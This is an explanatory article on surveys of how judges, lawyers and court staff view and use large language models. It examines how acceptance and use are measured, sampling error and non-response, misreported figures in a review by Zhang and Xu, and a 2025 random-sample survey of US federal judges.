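# What judges, lawyers and the public say about large language models in courts, and what they do

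## What do these surveys measure?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that produce text in reply to a request. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, runs on one. Lawyers and judges read and write for a living, so people soon asked whether such programs belong in legal work. Since 2023, universities, courts, bar associations and software companies have asked judges, lawyers and the public this question in many surveys, and some have also asked who uses the programs. Most surveys use the term "generative AI", which also covers programs that make images or sound, but in a legal survey it nearly always means a tool built on an LLM.

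In March 2023 the Thomson Reuters Institute, the research arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, surveyed 443 people at midsize and large law firms in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. *ChatGPT and Generative AI within Law Firms* (2023) reports that 82% thought generative AI can be applied to legal work, 51% thought it should be, and 3% said their firm was using it. These are answers to three different questions. They can look contradictory when treated as answers to the same question, which causes much of the confusion about the subject.

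Respondents may also have different tools in mind. General-purpose tools are chatbots for any subject, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or Gemini. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that public chatbots do not take their answers from authoritative databases and may cite cases that do not exist, known as hallucinated citations. A legal-specific tool, such as Westlaw's AI research or Lexis+ AI, connects an LLM to a database of legal sources. In the products that *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested for errors, the software first retrieves documents from the database and the model then writes an answer from them. That makes an invented case less likely, but *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American federal judges, points out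 that it is harder to stop the model from misstating what a real case decided.

Opinions about LLMs in courts can also depend on the task, which may be legal research, summarising evidence and submissions, drafting a letter or a judgment, informing a decision, or making the decision itself. The English guidance lists summarising and administrative work as potentially useful. It advises against using the tools to find law that the judge cannot check independently, and against using public chatbots for legal analysis. A judge who fully agreed with the guidance would support using LLMs for summaries but not for research, and so would have no good answer to a question about "legal work" in general.

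### Eight different questions

Anna Reid, an invented example, is an associate at a firm of forty lawyers. She thinks LLMs summarise documents well and that lawyers should use them for this. Last spring she used ChatGPT once, to shorten a memo. Her firm provides no LLM tool, and its policy forbids public chatbots. She plans to start using one regularly when the firm buys it.

| Measure | Question | Her truthful answer |
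|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard of generative AI? | Yes |
| Capability belief | Can lawyers apply LLMs to legal work? | Yes |
| Normative acceptance | Should they? | Yes |
| Intention | Do you plan to use one in your work? | Yes |
| Any individual use | Have you ever used one in your work? | Yes |
| Regular use | Do you use one every week? | No |
| Institutional adoption | Does your firm or court provide one, or build one into its work? | No |
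| Permission | Does your firm or court allow you to use one? | No |

The acceptance–use gap is the difference between the share of respondents who accept LLMs in legal work and the share who use them. Reid, who accepts them, counts as a user if "use" means having ever used a tool but not if it means weekly use, so she adds to the gap only under the second definition. The gap is therefore defined only for a particular pair of measures, and anyone who reports it has to name both. In the 2023 figures, the gap between respondents who said LLMs can be applied to legal work and those who said their firm is using them is 79 percentage points. It falls to 48 points if acceptance means saying that LLMs should be applied. Neither figure measures use by lawyers like Reid who tried a chatbot on their own.

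The subtraction also doesn't show how many people accept LLMs without using them. Suppose 50% of a sample accept LLMs and 40% use them. The gap is 10 points, but the share who accept and do not use them could be as low as 10%, if every user accepts them, or as high as 50%, if no user does. Only a table that cross-tabulates the two answers gives the actual share. The gap can also be negative, when more people use the tools than approve of them. Similarly, people may use tools without permission. LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site, reported that in a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey of professionals in law, tax and related fields, 34% said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

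Individual use and firm-wide adoption can differ widely. In a survey by the legal software company 8am, nearly 70% of legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools for work, while firm-wide adoption was 34%, according to the ABA Journal. Writers sometimes report one as the other. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives 55% as the figure for individual use of public chatbots by people at law firms, but The Daily Record (2026), a legal newspaper, reported it as 55% of firms. The phrase "firms using AI" can describe a firm where one associate in ten uses ChatGPT or a firm that has bought licences for everybody.

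The gap between "ever used" and "uses regularly" can be even wider. The clearest measurement comes from outside law. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with records of 712,930 submissions they had made as paid participants in online research. About 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it had helped with only 1% of all submissions. Lawyers' habits may be very different, but someone who answers yes to "have you ever used it?" could still be using it almost any amount.

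Percentages also depend on who is counted. In the 2026 report, 82% of people who currently used generative AI did so at least weekly. That figure excludes people who did not use it.

### Who answers

In a random sample, researchers draw names by lot from a list of the people they want to describe. In a self-selected sample, people choose to take part, for instance by clicking on a link in a newsletter. The European Survey Research Association holds in *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026) that random samples give less biased results even when few of the people invited reply, and that adding volunteers to a self-selected sample does not fix the bias. NORC, an American survey organisation, mentions cases in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be Dangerous Gamble* where random samples put something at 5% of the population and non-random online samples put it at 45 to 55%.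 Fraudulent respondents, some of them now AI programs, cause part of that difference. They are probably a smaller problem when a researcher writes to judges at their court addresses.

The response rate is the share of the people invited who answer. A low rate makes a result wrong only if those who answer differ from those who don't on what the survey measures. This error is called non-response bias. For example, if half of all judges use LLMs, and users are twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey about AI, two thirds of the replies will come from users. The bias could run the other way if judges who use the tools would rather not discuss them.

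Social desirability bias is respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good. It could push lawyers' answers about ChatGPT in either direction. A lawyer might deny using it for fear of looking careless after newspaper stories about invented cases, or claim to use it for fear of looking backward at a firm that advertises its technology. Jaitley and colleagues raise the same possibility for judges, who might want to be seen as protecting the traditions of the bench or as modernising it.

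Researchers can use a list experiment to test whether people answer sensitive questions honestly. They show one group a few harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement fits, without anyone having to admit to it. Sehgal and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with 2,500 online workers. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list method estimated 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But online workers risk little by admitting this, and a lawyer who has broken a firm's policy or a court's rule risks more, so the result is weak evidence that lawyers answer honestly.

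Proxy reporting means answering on behalf of others, as when a judge reports what the law clerks do. Almost every figure for institutional adoption relies on it, because an associate or a librarian answers for the whole firm. Respondents often do not know what their organisation does. In the 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 40% could not say whether their organisation measured the return on its AI tools. Such figures are also shares of respondents rather than firms, and several respondents may work at the same firm.

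### What the margin of error covers

Survey reports usually give one measure of uncertainty, the margin of error. It describes how far a result may be from the truth only because the researchers heard from a sample and not from everyone, so it doesn't reflect most of these problems. In the federal judges' survey, for example, 112 judges answered out of a population of 1,738.

Suppose half of the 112 respondents say yes to a question. The standard error of a share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.25/112), or 0.0472. Multiplying this by 1.96, to cover 95 samples out of 100, gives a margin of error of 9.3 percentage points.

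This first figure assumes a practically endless population. Here the 112 are a noticeable part of the whole, so less remains unknown, and the finite-population correction allows for that. It is √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population: √(1,626/1,737) = 0.968. Multiplying 9.3 by 0.968 gives 9.0. The true share then lies between 41% and 59%, at 95% confidence. (Had all 1,738 judges answered, the correction would be zero and so would the margin.)

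The margin is widest for a result of 50% and shrinks to about 5 points for a result of 10%. It is larger for subgroups, at about 17 points for the 32 magistrate judges who answered. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), by the pollsters' association AAPOR, explains that the calculation does not apply to surveys in which people opt in. A ±3 reported for an open web poll of lawyers therefore does not have the same meaning.

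Even for the judges, the margin of error formula assumes that the 112 who replied were drawn at random from the 1,738. The researchers drew a random sample of 502, and 390 of those did not reply. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows how to calculate the worst case. Suppose 56 of the 112 answered yes. If none of the 390 would have said yes, the share among all 502 is 56/502, or 11%. If all of them would have, it is 446/502, or 89%. Without any information about the judges who did not reply, the share could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 89%, and a bigger sample with the same response rate would hardly narrow that range.

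Any reasonable guess about the judges who didn't respond gives a much narrower range than the two extremes, but the result then depends on that guess, and the ±9 margin doesn't include one. The margin also leaves out errors from misread questions, flattering answers and mistaken proxy reports. Election polls give a rough idea of how much these omissions matter, because they can be checked against the actual result. In *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, Courtney Kennedy (2024) of the Pew Research Center cites a review of 2020 polls in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin, and an earlier proposal to double the margin. Doubling would give the judges' survey a margin of ±18, but that factor comes from polls of voters, and there will be no later result to show how many judges use ChatGPT.

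### Who commissions the surveys

Northwestern University ran the judges' survey with the New York City Bar Association. Courts also survey their own judges and staff. The American Bar Association runs a regular Legal Technology Survey, which the trade press often quotes (e.g. Wisconsin Law Journal, 2026). But many of the most quoted figures come from companies that sell to lawyers. One is Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and sells an AI assistant called CoCounsel. Another is 8am, which makes the practice software MyCase. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports on 8am's survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals.

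A company of this kind can profit from low use, which means an untapped market, or from high use, which lets it tell the hesitant that they are late. The Thomson Reuters Institute made the second argument in 2026, writing, "The chance to be an AI early adopter has come and gone." No one has to invent a number, because the sponsor chooses whom to ask, what to ask and which answer to put first. For the 2026 report, Thomson Reuters supplied the lists of people to invite, and the survey's administrators screened out anyone unfamiliar with AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research, lists a focus on AI users as one of the problems with survey samples. Screening for familiarity has a similar effect and probably raises every figure for use. The method note does not give the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate.

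It is harder to check whether a company has emphasized the findings that suit it. Another Thomson Reuters survey in 2026 found that 41% of professionals lacked access to AI tools built for professional work on verified content. LawNext observed that the survey's findings "closely align" with the way the company markets its own legal AI. The 41% may well be accurate, but ESRA advises great caution with results that suit the people who paid for them. It recommends that reporters ask who could have been in the sample, how the researchers chose them, how many they invited and how many took part. Jaitley and colleagues answer all four questions. A university survey with 112 replies can still have a larger error than a company survey with 1,500, but its readers can see where the error might come from.

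## Where do the best-known figures for the gap come from?

Two pairs of figures are commonly used to illustrate the gap between accepting LLMs and using them. In the first, 82% of lawyers believe in LLMs and 3% use them. In the second, 9% of American judges accept LLMs and 68% are unsure. Both pairs come from surveys that the Thomson Reuters Institute ran in 2023, but their meaning has changed as people have repeated them.

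### 82% and 3%

The law-firm survey ran online from 21 to 31 March 2023. The Thomson Reuters Institute invited people at midsize and large firms, along with law-firm members of a Thomson Reuters panel, the Influencer Coalition. Of the 443 who answered, 62% worked at firms with 30 to 179 lawyers and the others at larger ones, so the results leave out lawyers who practise alone or in small firms. About a third of respondents were partners, 30% were associates and 26% other lawyers. The rest were paralegals, librarians, executives and technology managers.

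While 82% thought that generative AI can be applied to legal work, 7% said it cannot and 10% did not know. Fewer thought that it should be, with 51% in favour, 24% against and 25% who did not know. The 3% comes from a question about the firm's own operations. In answer to the same question, another 2% said their firm was planning to use the tools, 34% said it was considering whether to, and 60% said it had no plans.

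It is easy to say yes to "can", because the question specifies no task or standard of quality. One respondent had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it misunderstood a case and made up citations. This person opposed using the tools for legal work, but someone with the same experience could truthfully say that the tools can be applied to it. The share who said yes to "can", 82% overall, also stayed roughly the same across countries, firm sizes and job titles, while the answers about "should" varied. In Canada 62% thought lawyers should apply the tools to legal work, against 41% in the United Kingdom. Partners were more favourable (59%) than associates (52%) or other lawyers (44%). The drop in yes answers from "can" to "should" was split about evenly between "no" and "don't know", so many people who saw a use for LLMs had not decided whether lawyers should use them.

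A question about the firm can miss a lawyer who uses ChatGPT heavily. Charlotte Woolven-Brown, a partner at the British firm Sternberg Reed, told the Institute in an interview that she used ChatGPT every day, and more than Google, for things including letters and statements. A lawyer who used it as much at a firm with no purchases or plans would have been right to choose "no plans". The Institute says many lawyers had experimented with ChatGPT but gives no percentage.

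The 3% figure is shaky even as a measure of firms. The question asked about "firm operations", which covers more than legal work. Among respondents whose firms were using or planning to use the tools, more than half named knowledge management and back-office functions as possible uses, and smaller shares named drafting briefs or contracts. The four published answers add up to 99%, which leaves no room for respondents who did not know what their firm was doing, and there were probably many. When the Institute asked whether the firm used other kinds of AI, 24% did not know. When it asked whether the firm had concerns about the risks of generative AI, 54% of associates did not know, compared with 19% of partners. Associates were also more likely than partners to answer that their firm had no plans (67% against 54%), perhaps because some of them had not heard of the plans.

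The percentages are also based on fewer than 443 people. The report's subgroups add up to 405, both by country (257 respondents in the United States, 88 in the United Kingdom and 60 in Canada) and by firm size (248 and 157). A companion report on company lawyers explains that the Institute counted only people who had heard of the tools or who used other forms of AI. If none of the other 38 thought LLMs applicable to legal work, the 82% would fall to 75% of everyone who answered.

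The most quoted figure for lawyers' use of LLMs, 3% of 405 respondents, represents only 12 to 14 people. At large firms 5% of 157 respondents reported use, which must be 8 people, and at midsize firms 2% of 248 did, which is 4 to 6. Three more such answers could have raised the overall figure to 4%. Of the roughly 20 people whose firms were using the tools or planning to, 19%, or about four people, described the use as wide-scale.

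For its companion report, *ChatGPT and Generative AI within Corporate Law Departments* (2023), the Thomson Reuters Institute put the same questions to 587 people in corporate legal departments in the same three countries from 11 to 25 April 2023. It based its main results on 559 of them. Again, 82% thought LLMs can be applied to legal work. 54% thought their departments should use LLMs for that work, 16% thought they should not and 30% were unsure. Use was a little higher than at law firms, with 5% saying their department was using the tools and 6% saying it was planning to.

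A separate sample gave nearly the same answers on "can" and "should", which makes the law-firm results more credible, though the Institute recruited both samples in much the same way and they could share a bias. Only 44% of the company lawyers thought their outside law firms should use LLMs for legal work, ten points fewer than thought their own departments should. Price was one reason. A senior legal officer objected to paying for ten hours of work on a memo that AI had helped to produce in half an hour. Most of these clients (83%) did not know whether their outside firms used the tools, and 6% said the firms did, twice the 3% that the law firms' own people had reported a few weeks before. The two figures need not conflict, since a company may hire several firms, but they show how much a number this small depends on who answers.

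Four months after ChatGPT's release, there was a large gap between what respondents thought possible and what their firms had adopted. Only half of respondents approved of LLMs, and the survey did not measure how many held back from using them. The short version, "82% believe, 3% use", is therefore misleading, because it suggests that nearly all lawyers approved of LLMs and nearly all of them held back.

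### 9% and 68%

The figures for judges come from an online survey that ran from 2 to 17 November 2023. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *State of the Courts Report 2024* (2024) gives the sample as 223 people at American state, county and municipal courts, of whom 101 were judges. The other 122, whom the Institute calls court professionals, included staff attorneys, law clerks, clerks of court and administrators. The report gives no response rate. The results also can't be compared with earlier ones, because the Institute's previous court survey closed two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

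When asked whether generative AI can be used in a court setting, 15% of respondents said yes, 17% said no, and 68% said they were unsure or did not have enough information. When asked whether it should be used there, 9% said yes, 33% said no, and 58% said they were unsure or did not have enough information.

Joining the two answers understates the opposition by almost a third and makes court personnel look more undecided than they were. A reader told that 9% accept LLMs and 68% are unsure would conclude that the remaining 23% are against them, but 33% were.

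The report's executive summary may explain how the numbers came to be combined. It gives the 15% and the 9% in one sentence and the 68% in the next, where it says that the people who were unsure "said the opposite" of those in favour. But being unsure is not the opposite of being in favour. The answer option combined hesitation with lack of information, and many of the comments were about lack of information. Warren (2024), in *Court personnel remain unsure about Gen AI usage, want accuracy assurances*, quotes a state judge who did not know enough about the systems to be confident that they were safe, and a law clerk who complained that chambers staff never get adequate training in new technology. When the Institute asked about lawyers and other parties using generative AI in the courtroom, 59% replied that they did not know enough to have an opinion. The 68% is probably a better measure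 of how little court personnel knew about LLMs in late 2023 than of what they thought of them.

The results for judges alone are incomplete. Warren, who works at the Institute, reports that 69% of judges were unsure whether generative AI can be used in courts, compared with 66% of other personnel. When asked whether it should be used, 67% of judges were unsure, compared with 50% of the others. Neither Warren's article nor the full report gives the share of judges who answered yes or no to these questions, so they don't show how many judges accepted LLMs.

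The published percentages do, however, limit how many judges could have been in favour. In the results by type of court, 11% of the 162 people at state courts (18 people) and 5% of the 61 at county and municipal courts (3 people) thought generative AI should be used. If all 21 were judges, 21% of judges accepted LLMs in court, and if none were, the share was zero. The true figure for judges could be 9%, but it could equally be half or twice that.

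The same arithmetic allows a comparison of opposition in the two groups. Since 67% of the 101 judges were unsure, only 33 gave a definite answer, so at most about a third of the judges answered no. Among the 122 other personnel, 61 gave a definite answer. Even if all 21 people in favour were among those 61, the other 40 were against, which is also about a third of the group. Judges were therefore at most as likely as other personnel to reject LLMs outright. They may have been less likely to approve, and they were clearly more likely to be unsure.

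The courts report measures use in a list of technology systems, where 3% of respondents were using generative AI, 4% planned to install it within twelve months and 93% did neither. The 9% and 68% figures do not measure use. The 3% is again very few people, six or seven, all at state courts. The reference to installing suggests a system that the court provides, so a judge who occasionally opened ChatGPT in a browser might well be among the 93%.

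The table sets the three surveys side by side, in per cent.

| | Law firms, March 2023 | Company legal departments, April 2023 | State and local courts, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents counted | 405 | 559 | 223 |
| Can be used: yes / no / unsure | 82 / 7 / 10 | 82 / not published | 15 / 17 / 68 |
| Should be used: yes / no / unsure | 51 / 24 / 25 | 54 / 16 / 30 | 9 / 33 / 58 |
| Organisation uses it | 3 | 5 | 3 |
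| Organisation plans to | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Reported use was about equally rare everywhere, but acceptance varied. If acceptance means thinking that LLMs should be used, it exceeded use by 48 points at law firms and 6 points at courts. Hardly any court personnel thought LLMs should be used, so acceptance could not exceed use by much. The comparison is rough. The court survey came seven months later, covered one country, and asked about "a court setting" where the others asked about "legal work". It also counted people who knew nothing of the tools, whom the law-firm results mostly leave out. These differences could explain part of the drop in acceptance from 51% at law firms to 9% at courts, but hardly all of it.

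### How a review changed the numbers

Both pairs appear, in their short form, in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, a review by Zhang and Xu (2025) of Yunnan University in China. They collected surveys from 2023 to 2025 to find out why people accept LLMs for some legal tasks and reject them for others. They conclude that people welcome the consistency of LLMs in technical work such as document review but distrust it where a case calls for judgement. They add that groups with more power in the legal system, with American judges as the first example, accept LLMs less because they see them as a threat to their autonomy.

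Zhang and Xu report that 9% of these judges were in favour and 68% were uncertain, but these figures come from different questions and describe all 223 of the Institute's respondents. A few paragraphs later, they put the share of uncertain judges at 58%. That is the correct figure for the question about "should", but it again covers all respondents. Among judges, 67% were unsure. Their table describes the source as a survey of more than 1,700 professionals, which is nearly eight times the actual sample and about seventeen times the number of judges in it. A random sample of 1,700 judges would have a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with about 10 points for a sample of 101.

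A reader would have trouble checking the figures, because the review cites two other reports. One is the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2024 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2024), which covers law firm finances and came out in January 2024, before the Institute published the court survey on 21 February. It has a few pages on AI, including a chart of how 640 legal professionals felt about it, but no survey of judges. The other is the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024). Its chapter on the courts discusses faked evidence and judges' orders about AI in court filings, and contains neither figure. The Task Force also ran a survey, but it was about teaching, and 29 law school deans and faculty members completed it.

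The review also misreports the law-firm figures. It says that 82% of "international lawyers" think LLMs applicable and 3% actually use them, which turns a statement about firms into one about individuals. Elsewhere Zhang and Xu compare the 51% who thought the tools should be applied to legal work with the same 3%, and call the difference a deviation between acceptance and practice. They also give 62% as the share of lawyers with concerns about accuracy. In the original survey, 62% said that their firms had concerns about risk of any kind, and accuracy was one of several concerns they named.

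Some other entries have similar problems. In Zhang and Xu's table, 2% of Americans highly trust ChatGPT for information about elections, but in the text they write that 2% highly trust LLMs with "key decisions". They also quote error rates of 17% and more as evidence about sentencing recommendations, but those rates come from *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested legal research tools.

People at courts accepted LLMs less than people at law firms did on both questions, so the broad contrast survives the corrections. Zhang and Xu's explanation from power holds up less well. Among the people who answered the survey, judges did not reject the tools more often than the clerks and administrators who work for them, although one would expect them to if they resisted LLMs because they had the most authority to lose. Judges differed from their staff in being more uncertain. That could come from caution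 about their own position, as Zhang and Xu would probably say, or from having had less contact with the tools.

Another of the review's citations makes the numbers look newer than they are. Zhang and Xu credit the 82% and the 3% to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), a report on law firms' results for the last quarter of 2024, but the survey answers date from March 2023. In the next sentence, they write that American lawyers' use rose from 19% in 2023 to 79%, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% unless the reader knows that the 3% is older and counts firms. Use has risen greatly since these surveys. A majority of legal professionals used AI by December 2025, according to Above the Law's *Lessons from the ABA's Second Report on the Next Phase of Legal AI* (2025). Courts, however, had still "generally been slow to adopt" it, according to the Thomson Reuters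 Institute's *Staffing Operations and Technology 2025 survey of State Courts* (2025).

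## What do American judges and court staff think, and how often do they use the tools?

The 2023 court survey did not show how many judges had tried an LLM on their own. The Northwestern survey of December 2025 is a much better source on federal judges. Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal judges of four types. District judges hold trials, appeals judges review their decisions, magistrate judges handle much of the preliminary work in the trial courts, and bankruptcy judges deal with insolvency. The researchers randomly picked about 29% of each type, 502 judges in all. This stratified random sample kept the four types in proportion among the judges invited. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, the team knows of no earlier random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use.

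The judges received a notice by email on 1 December, a five-minute questionnaire the next day, and reminders until the survey closed on 19 December. Of the 112 who replied, four wrote back only to say that they did not use AI, and the researchers counted them as non-users. Between 108 and 110 judges answered each of the other main multiple-choice questions.

### What federal judges use

Of the 112 judges, 69 (62%) had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work and 43 had never used any, though the share of non-users was higher on a later question in the same survey. Six judges used a tool daily, 19 weekly, 22 monthly and 22 rarely. Overall, 22% of the judges used one at least weekly, and almost two thirds of those who used the tools did so monthly or less.

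Westlaw's AI research tool was the most common, with 38% of judges reporting at least some use, followed by ChatGPT (29%), CoCounsel (21%), and Copilot and Gemini (15% each). One judge had used Claude. Of the 32 judges who had used ChatGPT, 19 said they used it "rarely" and none said "daily". All six judges who used AI daily used Westlaw's tool every day. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that about 15% of judges used a legal-specific tool at least weekly, compared with 11% for a general-purpose one.

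Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges prefer legal-specific tools because they know the vendors and consider the products more reliable. Some of the judges' comments support this. One wanted to use the AI built into the two big legal databases, trusting it not to invent cases, but said this was not yet allowed. Another wrote that the judiciary had approved almost no AI tools, so the judge used what was available through Westlaw. A third worked in a district that was still waiting for tools from a pilot programme. Some judges may therefore use Westlaw's AI because it is available to them rather than because they prefer it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these reasons.

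It is also unclear how substantial some of this use is. The researchers deliberately left "AI" undefined. One judge's only use of it for work was occasionally looking at Gemini's answer when it appeared in a Google search. Another judge reported using no AI tools but said their spouse used them and passed on the research findings.

Legal research was the most common task. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, 30% used AI for research, 15.5% to review documents, 7% to summarise text or audio, and 5.5% to prepare case timelines. More judges used AI to draft letters, emails and articles (7%) than to draft orders and opinions (2%). About 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", and two judges ticked "make decisions", though the survey doesn't show what those two meant by it.

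This order of tasks is nearly the opposite of the one in the English guidance, which recommends AI for summaries and warns against using it to find law that the judge cannot check. But many American judges described research as a first step. They used AI to get oriented in an unfamiliar area of law and then looked up the cases themselves, which makes the conflict with the guidance smaller.

The percentages for each type of judge are based on small groups. For appeals judges, the table gives numbers of people, most of which were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

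| | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 92 | 177 | 182 | 51 |
| Replied | 31 | 32 | 43 | 6 |
| Response rate | 33.7 | 18.1 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| Use AI at work weekly or daily | 32 | 22 | 14 | 2 of 6 |
| Never use AI at work | 35.5 | 37.5 | 46.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Formally prohibit AI in chambers | 7 | 27 | 26 | 1 of 6 |
| Optimistic about AI in the judiciary | 40 | 47 | 40.5 | 4 of 6 |
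| Concerned about it | 50 | 30 | 48 | 1 of 6 |

(In their discussion of limitations, Jaitley and colleagues swap the response rates of magistrate and district judges. The rates here match the numbers invited and replying.)

Bankruptcy judges in the sample were more than twice as likely as district judges to use AI weekly. The difference of 18 percentage points could be due to chance, because the groups had only 31 and 43 judges and the margin of error is about 19 points. All six appeals judges in the sample had used a tool, but six is too few to tell much about the other 171.

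### Private use and work use

Judges use AI more at home than at work. About 38% used it at least weekly in their private lives, for things like planning trips, choosing restaurants and repairing appliances, while 26% never did.

The two habits go together. The researchers sorted the 108 judges into a table with five frequencies of work use along one side and five of private use along the other. A chi-square test compares the number of judges in each cell with the number one would expect if the habits were unrelated. Its result, χ², grows with the differences. Cramér's V converts it into a measure of strength that runs from 0, for no association, to 1, for a perfect one:

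V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of judges, 108, and k is the number of frequencies, 5. Jaitley and colleagues report a V of 0.355, which corresponds to a χ² of about 54, and call the association moderate. If the habits were unrelated, the probability of a χ² at least this large would be about 4 in a million. That probability is approximate because 108 judges are spread over 25 cells, which leaves many cells almost empty. V is somewhat too high for the same reason, since unrelated habits would still produce a value of around 0.19 in a table of this size.

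According to the published counts, 63 of the 80 judges who used AI privately (79%) had also used it in their judicial work, compared with 6 of the 28 who never used it privately (21%).

This doesn't show that private use leads to work use. Judges may have learned the tools at home and brought them to chambers, or the other way round, or a liking for new technology may explain both. Lack of contact with AI can't explain why 17 judges used it only in private. One judge who used AI every day for passing questions wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases."

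### Chambers rules and training

Federal judges make the rules for their own chambers, the small office of law clerks and assistants who work for them. A third permitted AI in chambers, including 7% who encouraged it. Another 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without formally banning it, and 24% had no official policy. The rest had nobody working in chambers.

Judges with almost the same rule chose different labels. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it only for research in Westlaw. Another with "no official policy" allowed research with the Westlaw or Lexis products but no drafting. One who "permitted" AI let clerks research with it but not use it for reasoning or writing. The 20% figure for formal prohibition therefore overstates the share of chambers that ban all LLM use, and some of the third who permit AI allow only limited uses. Jaitley and colleagues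 concede that the option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was also ambiguous.

The judges said that staff used AI for legal research in 40% of chambers, ten percentage points more than the share of judges who said they did so themselves. Several judges added that they did not know what their clerks did. The researchers think judges are more likely to miss use by their staff than to report use that didn't happen. That seems right, so the real figure is probably higher.

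About 45% of judges said that the court administration had offered them no training, and 16% were not sure. Of the 42 who remembered an offer, 31 had attended. Jaitley and colleagues read this as unmet demand. The high attendance is weak evidence for that, since people who went to a training session are more likely to remember being offered one. The comments are better evidence, because several judges asked for training outright. Some judges have begun to organise it themselves. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes the Judicial AI Consortium, which Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell of Colorado founded with two other judges. One of the two, Xavier Rodriguez, is also a co-author of the Northwestern survey, although he saw only aggregated results and anonymised answers.

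### An even split

When asked about AI's potential for the judiciary, 47 judges (43.5%) were optimistic, 45 (41.7%) were concerned and 16 (14.8%) were neutral. Most judges in both the optimistic and concerned groups chose "somewhat" rather than "very".

The comments from the two sides overlap a good deal. One very optimistic judge expected AI to save significant judicial resources, provided that someone could confirm that its output was accurate. One very concerned judge thought AI could help summarise motion papers and begin research, but was wary of relying on it for anything deeper. Judges in both groups worried about invented cases and about people without lawyers using AI to produce long, sophisticated-looking filings with no merit. The concerned judges expressed the clearest fear that young lawyers will lose the ability to research and write, and one pointed out that the undergraduates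 of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030.

Optimism about AI's potential is the survey's closest measure of normative acceptance, though a judge can expect good things from AI in ten years and still think judges should not use it today. With this measure, the direction of the acceptance–use gap depends on how use is defined. The share of judges who are optimistic is 21 percentage points higher than the share who use AI tools weekly, but 18 points lower than the share who have ever used one.

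At least 22 of the 69 judges who had used AI in their work, or about a third, were neutral or concerned about it, since all 69 answered the question about outlook and only 47 judges in total were optimistic. Bankruptcy judges fit this pattern. As a group they had the highest rate of weekly use, and half of them were concerned.

### The 390 judges who did not reply

How far these results describe all federal judges depends on the people who did not answer. Dominitz and Manski's worst-case method gives these limits for the 502 judges invited:

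| | Among the 112 who replied | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a tool at work | 69 (62%) | 69/502 = 14% | (69 + 390)/502 = 91% |
| Use one weekly or daily | 25 (22%) | 25/502 = 5% | (25 + 390)/502 = 83% |

Both ranges are 78 points wide because 78% of the judges did not reply. Extending the ranges from the 502 judges to all 1,738 adds a few points of sampling error.

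The true figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme. The lowest is right only if none of the 390 judges who didn't respond had ever tried ChatGPT or Westlaw's AI, though most respondents from the same list had. The highest is right only if all 390 had used a tool, though 43 respondents never had. Judges also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a full inbox or a rule of never answering researchers, and that kind of non-response doesn't bias the result.

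The survey could overstate or understate AI use. Four people wrote back only to say that they did not use AI, which suggests that non-users saw little point in the questionnaire, and others may not have replied at all. On the other hand, December 2025 was an awkward time to admit to using AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), published on the day of the first survey email, reports that a New Jersey federal judge had banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers after an error that drew a senator's questions. The survey promised confidentiality but required an email address, which may have put off some AI users.

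Most federal judges have probably used AI at work, but this is uncertain because 390 of the 502 judges surveyed did not reply. A majority of the 502 have used a tool if at least 183 of those 390 (47%) have, which is 15 points below the rate among those who replied. If the non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to have tried a tool, the overall share would be 38%.

The finding that most do not use AI weekly is much less sensitive to non-response. For it to be wrong, 58% of non-respondents would have to use AI weekly, compared with 22% of respondents. Even if non-respondents were twice as likely as respondents to use it weekly, the overall share of weekly users would be 40%.

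Bankruptcy judges sent 28% of the replies but make up 18% of the judge population, and appeals judges were underrepresented. Weighting each type of judge by its actual share of that population raises the proportion who have used a tool only from 62% to 63% and leaves weekly use at 22%.

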